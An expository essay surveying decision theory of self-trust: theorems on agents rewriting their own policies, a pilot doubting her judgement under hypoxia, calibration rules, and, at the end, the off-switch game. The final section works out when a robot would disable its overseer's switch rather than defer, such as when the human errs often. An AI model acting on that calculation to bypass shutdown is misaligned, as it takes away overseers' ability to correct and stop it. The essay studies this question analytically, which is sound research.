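Demski and colleagues prove theorems about agents that could rewrite their own policies. They define trust as having no preference to modify, so they have to show that such an agent never strictly prefers a rewrite.

The model represents a policy as a table with one action for each observation, where the observation includes anything the agent remembers. Some actions change entries elsewhere in the table. Each of these has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but changes no entries. For example, a robot could rewire its circuits with a soldering iron, or only pretend to.

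Every policy that rewrites itself then has an equivalent that doesn't. To find it, replace each rewriting action with its look-alike and enter the changes in the table from the start. The new policy has the same outward behaviour. (The model excludes problems where this procedure would never finish, or where the result would depend on the order of the changes.)

Policy Fairness is the assumption that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. The theorem for UDT 1.1 follows almost immediately from it. For any policy that rewrites itself, there is one that doesn't and has the same expected utility, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. This means the agent has no reason to rewrite itself, but it still could, because the theorem allows ties.

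Some assumption about fairness seems unavoidable. An environment can fairly penalise an agent for walking east, since the agent could walk another way. It would be unfair, in this sense, to penalise an agent for being written in C++ or for how it reaches its decisions. If a benefactor gave $100 to every agent that did not use UDT, a UDT agent would have a reason to stop using it, however good its choices were.

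Policy Fairness also excludes a much more ordinary case, where thinking uses resources. Suppose Christiano's agent could replace its deduction engine, which takes 20 units to run, with a stored list of the same answers. It would behave the same outwardly and save 20 units, so it would have a good reason to rewrite itself. The theorem applies only if all methods of reaching the same choice use the same amount of resources.

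Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this result, because UDT 1.1 makes every decision at once and so never has to trust a later one. Real agents can't plan this way because there are too many policies to compare. With ten possible observations and four actions for each, there are 4¹⁰ policies, or slightly more than a million. With 100 observations there are about 10⁶⁰. UDT 1.0 would compare only four actions after each observation. It also leaves its responses to other observations open, which fits the Vingean principle.

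### Assuming that the agent coordinates with itself

UDT 1.0 would choose to rewrite itself in the button experiment, so it needs a further assumption, called Policy Coordination. This assumption states that if some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each of that policy's actions, considered separately, also looks at least as good as the agent's own action. The experiment violates this when *q* is 0.9, because pressing green twice is the better policy, but pressing green in either round looks worse than pressing red.

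If Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination hold, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a rewriting action. Suppose it did strictly prefer one at some observation. Policy Fairness implies that its policy is worth the same as an equivalent policy with no rewriting. By Policy Coordination, the equivalent policy's action at that observation looks at least as good as the rewriting action. Since that action doesn't rewrite anything, this contradicts the strict preference for rewriting.

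Here too, the authors criticise their own work, calling Policy Coordination "bold and unjustifiable" because it comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. Policy Coordination doesn't explain how the agent could come to trust its decisions by considering how it makes them.

### Trusting a decision because of how one makes it

Their last theorem tries to supply that explanation. It uses five assumptions:

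- Limited Self-Modification. A rewriting action changes exactly one response, at a different observation, and cannot force the agent to rewrite itself again.
- Fine-Grained Fairness. A rewriting action is worth the same as its look-alike would be if the agent's policy already contained the response that the rewrite forces.
- Faith in Joint Argmax. The agent values its best later choice at least as highly, before knowing which action that is, as it would if it knew.
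- Action Coordination. The agent is certain that the best later action considered by itself is also the best when it can choose its present action to match.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure. The agent is certain that UDT 1.0's rule determines all its choices, but needn't know which actions the rule will pick.

"Argmax" means the option with the highest value. A "later" response is shorthand for the response at another observation, since the model has no explicit account of time.

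V(*a*) is the expected utility of doing *a* now, and V(*a*, *b*) is that of doing *a* now and *b* later. The action *m* rewrites the agent, *m̂* is the look-alike of *m*, and *f* is the later response that *m* forces. "Joint" describes the later action in the best pair of actions, and "solo" describes the best later action considered by itself. The agent can understand both descriptions without knowing which actions they refer to. In each line below, the maximum over *a* covers only actions that don't rewrite anything.

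1. V(*m*) = V(*m̂*, *f*)
2. V(*m̂*, *f*) ≤ max over *a* of V(*a*, *f*)
3. max over *a* of V(*a*, *f*) ≤ max over *a* and *b* of V(*a*, *b*)
4. max over *a* and *b* of V(*a*, *b*) ≤ max over *a* of V(*a*, joint)
5. max over *a* of V(*a*, joint) = max over *a* of V(*a*, solo)
6. max over *a* of V(*a*, solo) = max over *a* of V(*a*)

Line 1 is Fine-Grained Fairness. It turns the rewrite into an ordinary action together with a fact about the agent's later response.

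Lines 2 and 3 need no special assumption. The look-alike is one of the actions *a* available now, so the best *a* is worth at least as much. The forced response is also one of the possible later actions *b*, so letting the agent choose the best *b* can't reduce the value.

The agent begins to trust itself in line 4. On the left, it knows which pair of actions it is evaluating, while on the right it knows only that its later action will be the one that belongs to the best pair. Faith in Joint Argmax allows it to leave the later action unspecified without reducing its estimate.

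Line 5 follows from Action Coordination, because the agent is certain that the two descriptions refer to the same action. Line 6 follows from Knowledge of Decision Procedure, because the agent is already certain that UDT 1.0 always takes the action that looks best by itself, so the "solo" condition adds no information.

Together, the lines imply that V(*m*) ≤ max over *a* of V(*a*), so some action that rewrites nothing is worth at least as much as the rewrite. The agent reaches this conclusion without predicting its later action.

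The third button in the memory experiment doesn't contradict the theorem. When *q* is 0.9, the best single response is red but the best pair is green and green, so the assumption of Action Coordination fails at line 5. When *q* is 0.5, the best single response is green and the best pair is still green and green, so the assumption holds.

An earlier version of the theorem did not cover even this favourable case. It assumed that learning one of the agent's responses would never change which response was best elsewhere. An agent that expects to press green would switch to red if it learned that its other choice was red, so it violates the earlier assumption but satisfies the newer one.

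### Knowing the value of a choice one has not made

Faith in Joint Argmax is the most demanding of these assumptions. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They think it almost violates the Vingean principle, because the agent needn't predict its later action but must estimate the action's value as well as if it could.

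The chess player who expects to beat a beginner is confident in a much looser sense. Suppose she gives her next move, whatever it turns out to be, an 80 per cent chance of winning, but would give one particular move 90 per cent if she examined it closely. An action that committed her to that move would then look better than leaving the choice open, even if she would probably have found it anyway.

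Her lower estimate may not be a mistake. Suppose an agent has two options, each worth 50, and its estimate of each is equally likely to be 40 or 60, independently of the other. The higher estimate will be 55 on average, but whichever option the agent picks is worth 50. An agent that understood its own errors would value its future choice at 50. The assumption requires it to value the choice at least as highly as the higher estimate, so it would be too optimistic on average. An ideal reasoner avoids this conflict because its estimates already allow for their own errors. The conflict affects agents with limited time, who most need to trust decisions they haven't yet worked out.

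The proof tolerates small violations. If the agent's estimate of its unknown best choice falls short of the required value by at most 2 units, line 4 and the conclusion both hold with 2 added to the right-hand side. No rewrite can then look more than 2 units better than leaving the policy alone, so the agent won't rewrite itself if the act of rewriting loses it 3 units.

The assumption sets no upper limit on how highly an agent rates its own future choices, so an agent that greatly overestimates them satisfies it easily and may have no wish to change itself. Pettigrew's test has the same weakness, since a courier with bad probabilities also passes it. Total Trust is one-sided in the same way, but the student could find evidence about the judge's record. The theorem takes the agent's high opinion of its own choices as given, whatever its source.

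### Agents that make mistakes

An agent might also rewrite itself because it contains a fault, but Knowledge of Decision Procedure excludes this case. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* proposed studying it by taking a program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly and changing its code slightly, so that it plays worse but still has the same goal. If the faulty program could reason about itself and edit its code, it would have a reason to undo the change. The commenter suggested solving the problem for small faults first, then for larger ones.

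Suppose an agent thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a fault will make it choose an outcome worth 0 tomorrow instead of one worth 10. Leaving the choice until tomorrow is then worth 9.5. If the agent already knows which action is right, it should force itself to take that action, which is worth 10. If it has only a guess that is 80 per cent likely to be right, forcing the action is worth 8, so it should leave the choice open. The agent has some reason to distrust its later self in both cases, but it should force the choice only when its present judgement is more than 95 per cent reliable.

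The theorem assumes that the agent is certain it follows its rule, so it covers neither calculation. Pettigrew similarly assumes that someone who adopts a decision theory will always pick an option it permits. Both results therefore concern whether a rule is worth keeping for an agent that can follow it, but an agent also has to know whether it can.

The limits on rewriting are severe too. A single action can change only one response, the change always works, and it can't lead to further changes. Demski and colleagues think they can relax these limits considerably, but expect some limit to remain for agents that learn from experience. Such an agent can't learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because at any time it will have seen only some of the consequences.

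The proof also requires the agent to estimate the results of its own estimates, since "the best later action" depends on what the agent expects each action to be worth. Demski and colleagues suggest that using the 2013 probabilistic system, which allows such self-reference, would improve their result, although the agent would still be unrealistic because that system is uncomputable. They describe all their proofs as sketches.

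### An updateless agent with poor early beliefs

A logical inductor can be computed, but combining it with UDT creates a new difficulty. A UDT agent does what it would have wanted at the start, when an inductor's beliefs can be almost anything. An agent that always deferred to those initial beliefs might ignore everything it had since worked out.

Demski and colleagues hope to avoid this by finding out when an updateless agent should act as if it had updated. They use a version of counterfactual mugging with a biased coin, where every bias is equally likely at first. The agent sees practice tosses before the toss that matters. If there are ten practice tosses and all land heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is 11/12.

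In one variant, the predictor considers what the agent would do after seeing those same ten tosses. The agent might gain $100 or lose $10, so agreeing to pay is worthwhile only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. The probability is 11/12, which is slightly higher, so UDT 1.1 refuses to pay, just as it would if it had updated on the practice tosses.

In another variant, the predictor considers what the agent would do after every possible series of practice tosses, weighted by their probabilities. UDT 1.1 then pays whatever it saw, because its response to these ten heads also affects what it receives in worlds where the tosses went differently. So the agent uses the evidence from the practice tosses exactly when the predictor does.

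The same applies to what an updateless agent learns by thinking. If its early beliefs were poor, it should act on its later ones unless it has a good reason to coordinate with versions of itself that reached different conclusions. Nobody has yet shown how to guarantee this for a reasoner like a logical inductor.

Part of the difficulty is that thinking changes an agent's beliefs without giving it a new observation in the ordinary sense. Demski and colleagues propose replacing observations in the policy with the agent's full set of beliefs. But a sentence listing all of an inductor's current probabilities is far longer than any sentence it currently assigns a probability. They credit Sam Eisenstat with an unpublished modification, called Bayesian logical induction, that extends the inductor's probabilities to these longer sentences. They conjecture that further conditions on the inductor's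 beliefs would allow UDT 1.0 to work in this setting.

In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski also mentions a limited tiling result for agents that already use logical induction. He has lost interest in the older approach of proving that each action is safe, and would rather show that the system as a whole has certain properties and will keep them.

### Actions that might disrupt the agent

The 2025 theorems assume that each action either rewrites the agent, with known and certain effects, or leaves it unchanged. But an ordinary action can also change the agent by accident, as when a robot climbing a ladder falls and damages its computer. Demski's later paper *Communication & Trust* (2025) drops this assumption and has the agent assign every action some probability of disrupting its computation.

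An agent can weigh this risk against the benefit of acting. Suppose climbing the ladder gains the robot 3 units and carries a 5 per cent risk of damage that would ruin a later choice. If the robot expects to gain 40 units from making that choice well, the risk reduces its expected gain by 2 units and it should climb. If it expects to gain 80 units, the risk reduces its expected gain by 4 and it should stay on the ground. The robot should therefore protect its later judgement more carefully when it expects that judgement to be better.

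According to Demski's writing notes (2025), the paper grew out of Scott Garrabrant's suggestion that the theorems might improve if instances of a UDT agent could communicate. The button experiment suggests why this might help. If the agent could leave itself a reliable note after pressing green, it would do best to press green again on reading the note. It would know this in the first round, so it would have a reason to press green then too, without having to force its later choice.

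Demski's first proof sketch was wrong, and he discarded several drafts of a formal version. He used the AI model Claude 4 while writing them, partly to find out how much it could help. He describes the published paper as an incremental improvement on the earlier one.

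## An agent with evidence that its judgement is impaired

The robot deciding whether to climb a ladder still trusted its judgement and wanted to protect it, but an agent can also learn that its judgement may already be impaired. *Lucky to be rational* (Elga 2008) describes a pilot who works through tricky calculations and becomes confident that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning. Hypoxia is hard to notice in oneself because the impaired reasoning can seem good, and a pilot who has it may feel more relaxed and confident than usual.

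Suppose a pilot's calculation leaves her 99 per cent sure that she has enough fuel. Landing early at a nearer airfield would lose her 1 unit of utility, and running out of fuel would lose her 20. Flying on has an expected loss of 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, so she should fly on. But suppose she also knows that pilots who conclude at her altitude that they have enough fuel are right only 60 per cent of the time. The expected loss from flying on is then 0.4 × 20 = 8, so she should land early.

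The two options are equally good if she has a 95 per cent chance of having enough fuel, so even a mild suspicion of hypoxia can change her decision. If she would be right 99 per cent of the time with enough oxygen and half the time without it, she should land once the probability of hypoxia is above about 8 per cent.

Elga argues that the pilot should lose confidence even if the altitude has not affected her and her calculation is flawless. In that case landing wastes 1 unit, but she can't tell this flight from the ones where she has made a mistake. Over 100 flights like hers, pilots who always land lose 100 units, while pilots who always fly on lose about 800.

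The altimeter reading is unusual evidence because it has nothing to do with how much fuel is in the tank. If the pilot saw fuel leaking, anyone who heard about the leak would have a reason to worry. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone on the ground who reached the same conclusion from the same instrument readings has no reason to give it up because the pilot may be short of oxygen. This suggests she should radio him. If he is right 99 per cent of the time and makes his mistakes independently of hers, his agreement raises her probability that the conclusion is correct from 0.6 to just over 0.99, and she can fly on.

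### Moving confidence to one's known accuracy

The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush has proposed a general rule for revisions like the pilot's. It uses a calibration curve, which gives, for each level of confidence an agent might have in a claim, the objective probability that the claim is true when the agent is that confident. Psychologists who measure such curves find that people with high confidence, including eyewitnesses, tend to be overconfident. Roush's rule is

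P(A | P(A) = *x* and PR(A | P(A) = *x*) = *y*) = *y*,

where P is the agent's own probability and PR is the objective one. In words, if you are confident to degree *x*, and claims like this are true with probability *y* when you are that confident, your confidence should be *y*. The pilot's *x* is 0.99 and her *y* is 0.6, so she should move to 0.6.

In the argument for the rule, the pilot knows that her confidence that she has enough fuel is 0.99, and that when it is 0.99 the objective probability that she has enough is 0.6. She can therefore infer that the objective probability is 0.6. David Lewis's Principal Principle requires a person's probability for a claim to match what she takes its chance to be, and Roush extends this to other objective probabilities.

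The rule can also raise confidence. A pilot who is right 95 per cent of the time when she feels 80 per cent sure should be 95 per cent confident. If she doesn't know how accurate she is, she can average over the possibilities. For example, if she thinks her accuracy at this altitude is equally likely to be 60 or 90 per cent, she should use 75 per cent, which gives an expected loss of 5, so she should still land.

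Some critics object that rules of this kind give too little weight to good reasoning. Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz imagined two people, Anton and Ana, who study the same evidence. Anton reasons correctly and concludes that a claim is true, while Ana reasons badly and concludes that it is false. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60 per cent of the time. Under a rule that sets confidence equal to expected reliability, each should be 60 per cent confident in their own conclusion, so Anton gains nothing from having reasoned well. Sliwa and Horowitz proposed that both should instead be 60 per cent confident in Anton's conclusion, because the evidence supports it. But Ana can't follow this advice, since she doesn't know which conclusion the evidence supports.

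Roush's rule gives more weight to the original reasoning, because the confidence that reasoning produced determines which point on the curve applies. Ana can follow this rule, but it still treats her and Anton alike if they started equally confident and have the same curve, so the objection still has some force.

Another difficulty is practical. Nobody lives long enough to establish their own curve for a particular claim in particular circumstances, so the pilot has to borrow figures from other pilots and other calculations, and the answer may depend on which figures she borrows. Perhaps 60 per cent of all such calculations at her altitude are right, but 90 per cent of those that pilots make in their first ten minutes there.

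Correcting each claim separately can also make an agent incoherent. Suppose the pilot gives three possible causes of a warning light probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If her curve lowers 0.8 to 0.6 and leaves 0.1 unchanged, the new probabilities add up to only 0.8, although one of the three must be the cause. She can't work out from the curve how to distribute the missing 0.2. She also shouldn't use the same curve to correct the 0.6 again, because the curve describes the accuracy of uncorrected opinions.

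### Impairment that one can foresee

If the pilot had considered all this before take-off, the reflection principle would have misled her, because it requires an agent to adopt now whatever probability she expects to have later. In 1991 the philosopher David Christensen objected to the principle with the example of a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Suppose you learn that you have just swallowed it, and that in an hour you will give probability 0.99 to being able to fly. The principle requires you to give it 0.99 now, but you should go on thinking that you can't fly.

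Defenders of the principle had argued that a bookmaker can take money for certain from anyone who violates it, by offering one bet now and another later. Christensen replied that a bookmaker could also do this to a husband and wife who disagree, by betting with each of them, though neither is irrational. A person who expects the drug to change her mind is like the couple, because she disagrees with her later self and has good reason to.

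In *Distorted Reflection* (2009), R. A. Briggs explains when the principle does hold. The agent must know her present probabilities, and she must be certain that she will learn only truths and update on them correctly. Updating correctly means that her new probability for a claim is the one she now gives it on the supposition of what she learns. If she will learn exactly one of several facts, then supposing that her later probability for a claim will be 0.7 amounts to supposing that she will learn one of the facts on which she now gives it 0.7. On that supposition, she should already give the claim 0.7.

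If she expects to believe a false report, she won't learn only truths, and if she expects the drug to change her mind, she won't update correctly. In either case, she has to discount her later confidence. With the drug, she should discount nearly all of the 0.99. The pilot should discount less. Before take-off, her probability of having enough fuel, given that she will be 99 per cent sure of it at high altitude, should be 0.6.

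An agent that foresees a distortion in its judgement can discount its later opinion, and it can also prevent itself from acting on that opinion. Ulysses knew that the sirens' song would make him want to steer towards them and wreck his ship, so he had his crew block their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore any order to release him. Suppose that losing the ship counts as a loss of 100, and that he would wreck it with probability 0.9 if he were free. Suppose also that there is a 5 per cent chance of some other emergency in which the ship would be lost without his orders. His expected loss is then 90 if he stays free and 5 if he is bound, so he should have himself bound. If the song overcame only one captain in 50, his expected loss from staying free would be 2, and he should stay free.

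Ulysses's plan took away his command only while the ship was within hearing of the song, and it relied on sailors whom the song could not affect. An agent that can rewrite its own decision rule could do the same without physical restraints, if it acts before the impairment begins.

Elga quotes a pilots' magazine which advises that hypoxia "should be feared, planned-for and anticipated." The pilot could resolve before take-off to land whenever she has been above 10,000 feet without extra oxygen. This rule would sometimes make her land unnecessarily, but it depends on an altitude she can read from a dial even if she can no longer do the fuel calculation. A resolution may still not be enough, because a pilot who feels unusually confident may decide that the rule doesn't apply to her. She may also need something that stops her from breaking it, as Ulysses needed ropes.

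### Evidence of being reliably wrong

Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish evidence that a faculty is unreliable, meaning it doesn't track the truth very well, from evidence that it is anti-reliable, meaning it tends to get things wrong. They argue that the two kinds of evidence call for extremely different responses.

One of their examples of unreliability is a man whose memory for students' names is getting worse. Suppose he is 99 per cent sure that a student is called Sarah, and then overhears someone call her Kate. If he is ten times as likely to hear this when her name is not Sarah as when it is, his confidence drops to about 91 per cent. But if he had already lowered his confidence to 90 per cent to allow for his poor memory, it would drop to about 47 per cent. An agent that knows it is unreliable should therefore be less confident and change its mind more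 easily in response to other evidence.

Anti-reliability is different, because a coherent agent that knows its present opinions cannot believe that most of them are wrong. If the pilot gives a claim probability 0.9 and knows this, she can give only 0.1 to the possibility that the answer she favours is wrong. She can never give that possibility more than 0.5, because she would then favour the opposite answer. Similarly, if she has ten beliefs and is at least 90 per cent sure of each, she expects at most one to be false, and she can give at most a 20 per cent probability to five or more being false. Egan and Elga prove bounds of this general kind.

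They recommend that an agent with evidence of its own anti-reliability give up the beliefs in question and conclude that it *has been* reliably wrong, rather than that it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this leaves the agent without a reason to revise. If the agent considers only its past self unreliable, its present opinion seems fine. If it considers its present self unreliable, it becomes incoherent.

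This objection seems too strong in the pilot's case. Her present confidence comes from a calculation she made some minutes ago, so learning that she was unreliable then is a reason to doubt what she believes now. Roush's approach offers another answer, on which the pilot can be 99 per cent sure that she has enough fuel while suspecting that the objective probability is lower. This is coherent as long as she is slightly uncertain about her own confidence or accuracy, and she can then use Roush's rule to resolve the conflict.

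If the pilot's calculations at high altitude were wrong nine times out of ten, she could reverse them, just as the machine could do the opposite of what box O recommended if box O were usually wrong. This would work because she can treat her calculation like the reading of a faulty gauge and form her final opinion separately.

Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, describes a case where this separation is impossible. A neurologist knows of a device that makes people believe their brains are in a certain state exactly when they are not. Someone switches it on while she is wearing it. Her brain is now in that state only if she doesn't believe it is, and not in it only if she does. Suspending judgement doesn't help, since that is also a way of not believing it. She can't be coherent, know what she believes and remain certain that the device works, all at the same time. Christensen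 finds it unclear what she should think.

Some philosophers have argued that a person's evidence that she is an anti-expert could be so strong that she should believe it, even if that makes her beliefs incoherent. *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise* (Bommarito 2010) makes the related claim that believing this about themselves sometimes makes real people more rational. A person who can't make all her opinions coherent anyway might reasonably accept one more conflict among them if believing she is an anti-expert makes her check her work.

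### Doubting the doubt

Elga assumes for simplicity that hypoxia does not interfere with the pilot's reasoning about how to respond to hypoxia. Without this assumption, there is a regress. The pilot used her brain to conclude that the same brain may be working badly. If she shouldn't trust her brain, it is unclear why she should trust this conclusion. But if she dismisses the conclusion, she seems to have no reason left to doubt her calculation.

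However, the pilot may still have reason to land even if she doubts her reasoning about hypoxia. Suppose she thinks that reasoning is only 50 per cent likely to be sound, and would go back to being 99 per cent sure of her fuel if it were not. Her overall probability of having enough fuel is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.795, which gives flying on an expected loss of 4.1, so she should still land. Flying on would be the better choice only if she were at least about 90 per cent sure that her doubt was mistaken. Moreover, if she distrusts her reasoning about hypoxia because she may be short of oxygen, she has the same reason to distrust her fuel calculation.

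The regress need not destroy the pilot's confidence, because further doubts can make her less sure how accurate she is without lowering her estimate. David Hume argued that every judgement needs a check on the reliability of the person making it, that this check is another fallible judgement, and that allowing for error at every level would eventually reduce the original probability to nothing. But a check can be mistaken in either direction. If the pilot comes to think her accuracy is equally likely to be 50 or 70 per cent, instead of 60, the average is still 60.

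To reach any conclusion, the pilot must rely on some reasoning she is not questioning at the time. This is the epistemic circularity that Alston found in attempts to check perception with perception. In practice, she can rely on the abilities that hypoxia is least likely to have impaired. Elga advises caution about "tricky matters", and reading an altimeter is much less tricky than doing an aeronautical calculation.

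Elga also argues that it must sometimes be reasonable to stand by a judgement that one cannot check any further. He imagines twins, Jill and Jack, whose parents tossed a coin to decide which of them would get a treatment that makes arguments for God seem more persuasive. Jill got the treatment, and it affects even her final opinion, the one she holds after taking the treatment into account. If it were never reasonable to stand by an opinion that one believed to be the product of a coin toss, no reasonable person could ever learn that her final opinions were produced that way. Elga finds this absurd, since the parents could show Jill a video of the coin toss.

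On Elga's account, the pilot should revise because she has evidence that she broke her own standards of reasoning. A person who discovers only that she got her standards by chance has no special reason to think she has broken them. An agent can use this distinction to decide when to start doubting and when it may stop, but the distinction doesn't help an agent whose standards are bad. Elga leaves that more general sceptical problem unsolved.

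### Keeping the verdict or revising it

Not everyone agrees that a pilot who calculated correctly should change her mind. Some philosophers argue that a rule of good reasoning still applies to a person who has evidence that she has broken it. Others hold that if her instrument readings support the conclusion that she has enough fuel, she is justified in believing it, whatever she thinks about how well they support it. She might then reasonably believe both that she has enough fuel and that her evidence may not support this.

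Christensen takes the opposite view. In his example, a volunteer in an experiment hears that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, and correctly concludes that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then tell him that his coffee contained a drug that makes 80 per cent of people get nearly all such puzzles wrong while feeling normal and confident. Christensen thinks the volunteer's confidence should fall dramatically. By Roush's rule it would fall to about 20 per cent, even if he is one of the people the drug doesn't affect. A friend who knows all this but hasn't drunk the coffee can remain sure of the answer. Christensen accepts that, on his view, even a perfect reasoner would have to give up some conclusions that she correctly sees to be true.

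Horowitz argues against keeping the verdict because doing so leads to strange further conclusions. Suppose the pilot still believes that she has enough fuel, but thinks that her evidence probably doesn't support this. She has to conclude that she reached the truth by luck. If she kept the belief only because she was short of oxygen, she should even be grateful for the hypoxia. By repeating this reasoning on other flights, she could build a record of apparent successes and decide that she was reliable after all, as Roxanne did with her fuel gauge.

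Thomas Kelly takes an intermediate position: whether an agent should reconsider depends on how strong the evidence is on each side. This seems right for many ordinary cases. If a known practical joker says with a smirk that he has put a hallucinogen in your coffee, you may not need to reconsider anything. A recalibrating agent can agree, because weak evidence of impairment should hardly change its estimate of its own accuracy.

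It helps a maximiser to compare policies by their average loss. If the pilot's calculations are 60 per cent accurate, always flying on loses 8 units per flight and always landing loses 1. Flying on only when her calculation was correct would lose 0.4. That would be the best policy, and it is close to what defenders of the original verdict recommend, but the pilot can't carry it out because she can't tell her correct calculations from her mistakes. The defenders may be right about what her evidence supports, but she should still land.

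### Acting on facts about oneself that one does not know

That comparison excluded the best policy because the policy depends on a fact the pilot can't detect. In *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, Isaacs and Levinstein argue that a decision theory may legitimately use some facts the agent is unsure of. People don't know their own minds perfectly, so an agent may be unsure of its probabilities, its utilities or which actions it can perform. Isaacs and Levinstein call these three things together the agent's decision situation. They propose "self-confident" decision theories, which evaluate each action on the supposition that the agent is in its actual decision situation, even if the agent is unsure what that situation is.

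Suppose Jane gives rain a probability of 0.5, but thinks there is only an even chance that this is her probability. Someone offers her a bet that wins $2 if her probability for rain is not 0.5 and loses $1 if it is. She values the bet at 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50, so a standard maximiser would accept. But anyone with Jane's probabilities is certain to lose this bet, because their probability for rain is 0.5. Isaacs and Levinstein consider such a choice irrational.

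A self-confident theory keeps the expected-utility formula but replaces the agent's probabilities with its probabilities conditional on D, its actual decision situation. For Jane, D includes the fact that her probability for rain is 0.5, so the bet is worth −$1 and she declines. The theory requires her choice to depend on this fact about her probability, but she doesn't have to discover it.

Standard maximisers can do even worse. Suppose Jane's probability for rain is either 0.6 or 0.4, and she thinks these equally likely. Two tickets cost 25 cents each. One pays $1 if it rains and her probability is 0.4, and the other pays $1 if it stays dry and her probability is 0.6. When her probability is 0.6, she thinks the first ticket has a 30 per cent chance of winning and the second a 20 per cent chance, so she buys only the first, which can't win. When it is 0.4, the chances are reversed and she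 buys only the second, which can't win either, so she loses 25 cents whatever happens.

Isaacs and Levinstein show that this kind of sure loss threatens any standard maximiser that lacks Total Trust in its own present estimates. Jane, who doesn't know her own probabilities, lacks it. When her actual probability for rain is 0.4, she gives rain only 0.4 even on the supposition that her probability for it is at least 0.6. A self-confident Jane would buy only the ticket that can still win. Supposing that her probability for rain is what it actually is, that ticket has a 40 per cent chance of paying $1, so it is worth 40 cents to her and costs 25.

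Their more general argument uses a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good. If an agent's actions neither affect the state of the world nor provide evidence about it, the agent expects to choose at least as well using its probabilities conditional on the true answer to a question as using its present ones. This holds even if the agent never learns the answer, so Jane should expect to do at least as well by using her probabilities conditional on her actual decision situation. But the theorem applies to a particular set of probabilities, so an agent that doesn't know which probabilities it has may not expect "my probabilities, whatever they are" to improve in this way.

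The proposal may be most practical for someone designing an agent. Isaacs and Levinstein imagine building a robot, Hal, that will always be uncertain about its own probabilities and utilities. Its designer can't give it perfect self-knowledge, but can provide some of the same benefits by making its choices depend directly on the probabilities and utilities it actually has.

The obvious objection is that such a theory can't guide the agent meant to follow it. A self-confident agent would bet its life to win a nickel that its decision situation is exactly what it is. It would always win, but it might expect to die and have no idea why it was taking the bet. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that standard theories have the same problem. If Jane doesn't know her probability for rain, she can't tell whether expected utility theory recommends an ordinary bet on rain.

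A self-confident theory is sometimes easier to follow. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He is fairly sure that he isn't one, but he thinks that only a psychopath would press it, and he doesn't know whether he really wants psychopaths dead. If he does, he is probably a psychopath, and pressing would probably kill him. If he doesn't, he has no reason to press. Under the self-confident version of causal decision theory, he shouldn't press in either case, so he can follow it without finding out what he wants. Under the standard version, the answer depends on what he wants, which he doesn't know.

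The theory uses truths about the agent's decision situation but not every truth, such as the agent's height. Isaacs and Levinstein defend this limit on the grounds that decision theory already works with the agent's probabilities, utilities and options, while using height would require additional machinery. Using the pilot's oxygen level would also require additional machinery, so a self-confident theory doesn't recommend that she fly on just because she is unimpaired and has calculated correctly.

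Self-confident maximisation could help a pilot who hasn't noticed how confident she is. Suppose she is 99 per cent sure she has enough fuel but doubts that she is that sure, and thinks that if she is, her chance of having enough is only 60 per cent. A standard maximiser would use the 99 per cent figure and keep flying, while a self-confident one would use the 60 per cent figure, which takes her actual confidence into account, and land. This state of mind is rare, since her opinions are coherent only if she thinks there is at most a 2.5 per cent chance that she is as confident as she is. She must also have some opinion that connects high confidence at that altitude with error. If she has never heard of hypoxia, she will probably keep flying under either theory.

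## An agent that a fallible overseer can switch off

The pilot who suspected hypoxia could ask someone on the ground to check her conclusion, but she still decided whether to land. An artificial agent may have an overseer who can switch it off. If the agent can disable the switch, it has to decide whether to do so, and that depends on whose judgement it expects to give better results.

The usual prediction is that it will disable the switch. The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up the reason as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper of which Russell is a co-author, looked for conditions under which a maximiser would keep the switch working. Their robot tries to maximise a human's utility but is unsure what she wants. It has a plan that is worth U to her, and it can do one of three things:

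- Act. It bypasses the human, for example by disabling the switch, and carries out the plan, which yields U.
- Stop. It switches itself off, which yields 0.
- Defer. It tells the human about the plan and waits. This yields U if she lets it go ahead and 0 if she switches it off.

They play only once, and asking her costs nothing.

### Deferring to a perfect judge

Suppose the human always knows whether the plan is good for her and switches the robot off exactly when it isn't. Deferring then yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. This is never less than U and never less than 0, so deferring does at least as well as acting or stopping whatever the plan is worth. The same must be true on average:

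E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. If the robot would otherwise have acted, deferring avoids the harm that the human prevents, which is worth the probability that the plan is harmful times the average harm when it is. If the robot would otherwise have stopped, deferring adds the benefit of the good plans she approves. So deferring is strictly better as long as the robot thinks the plan could be either good or harmful.

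For example, suppose the robot thinks the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops every bad plan. Even a robot that is 99 per cent sure of its plan should defer, since deferring is then worth 9.9 and acting 9.8. But the advantage of deferring is then only 0.1, so the robot would act if asking the human lowered the payoff by more than that.

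The robot benefits from waiting because the human's decision depends on the plan's value. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, regardless of the plan's value, waiting would be worth only 1 and the robot should act.

### A judge who makes mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision 20 per cent of the time, whether the plan is good or bad. She approves 80 per cent of good plans and 20 per cent of bad ones, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4. This is still better than acting. If her error rate is *e*, deferring is worth

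6(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 6 − 10*e*,

which equals 2, the value of acting, when *e* is 0.4.

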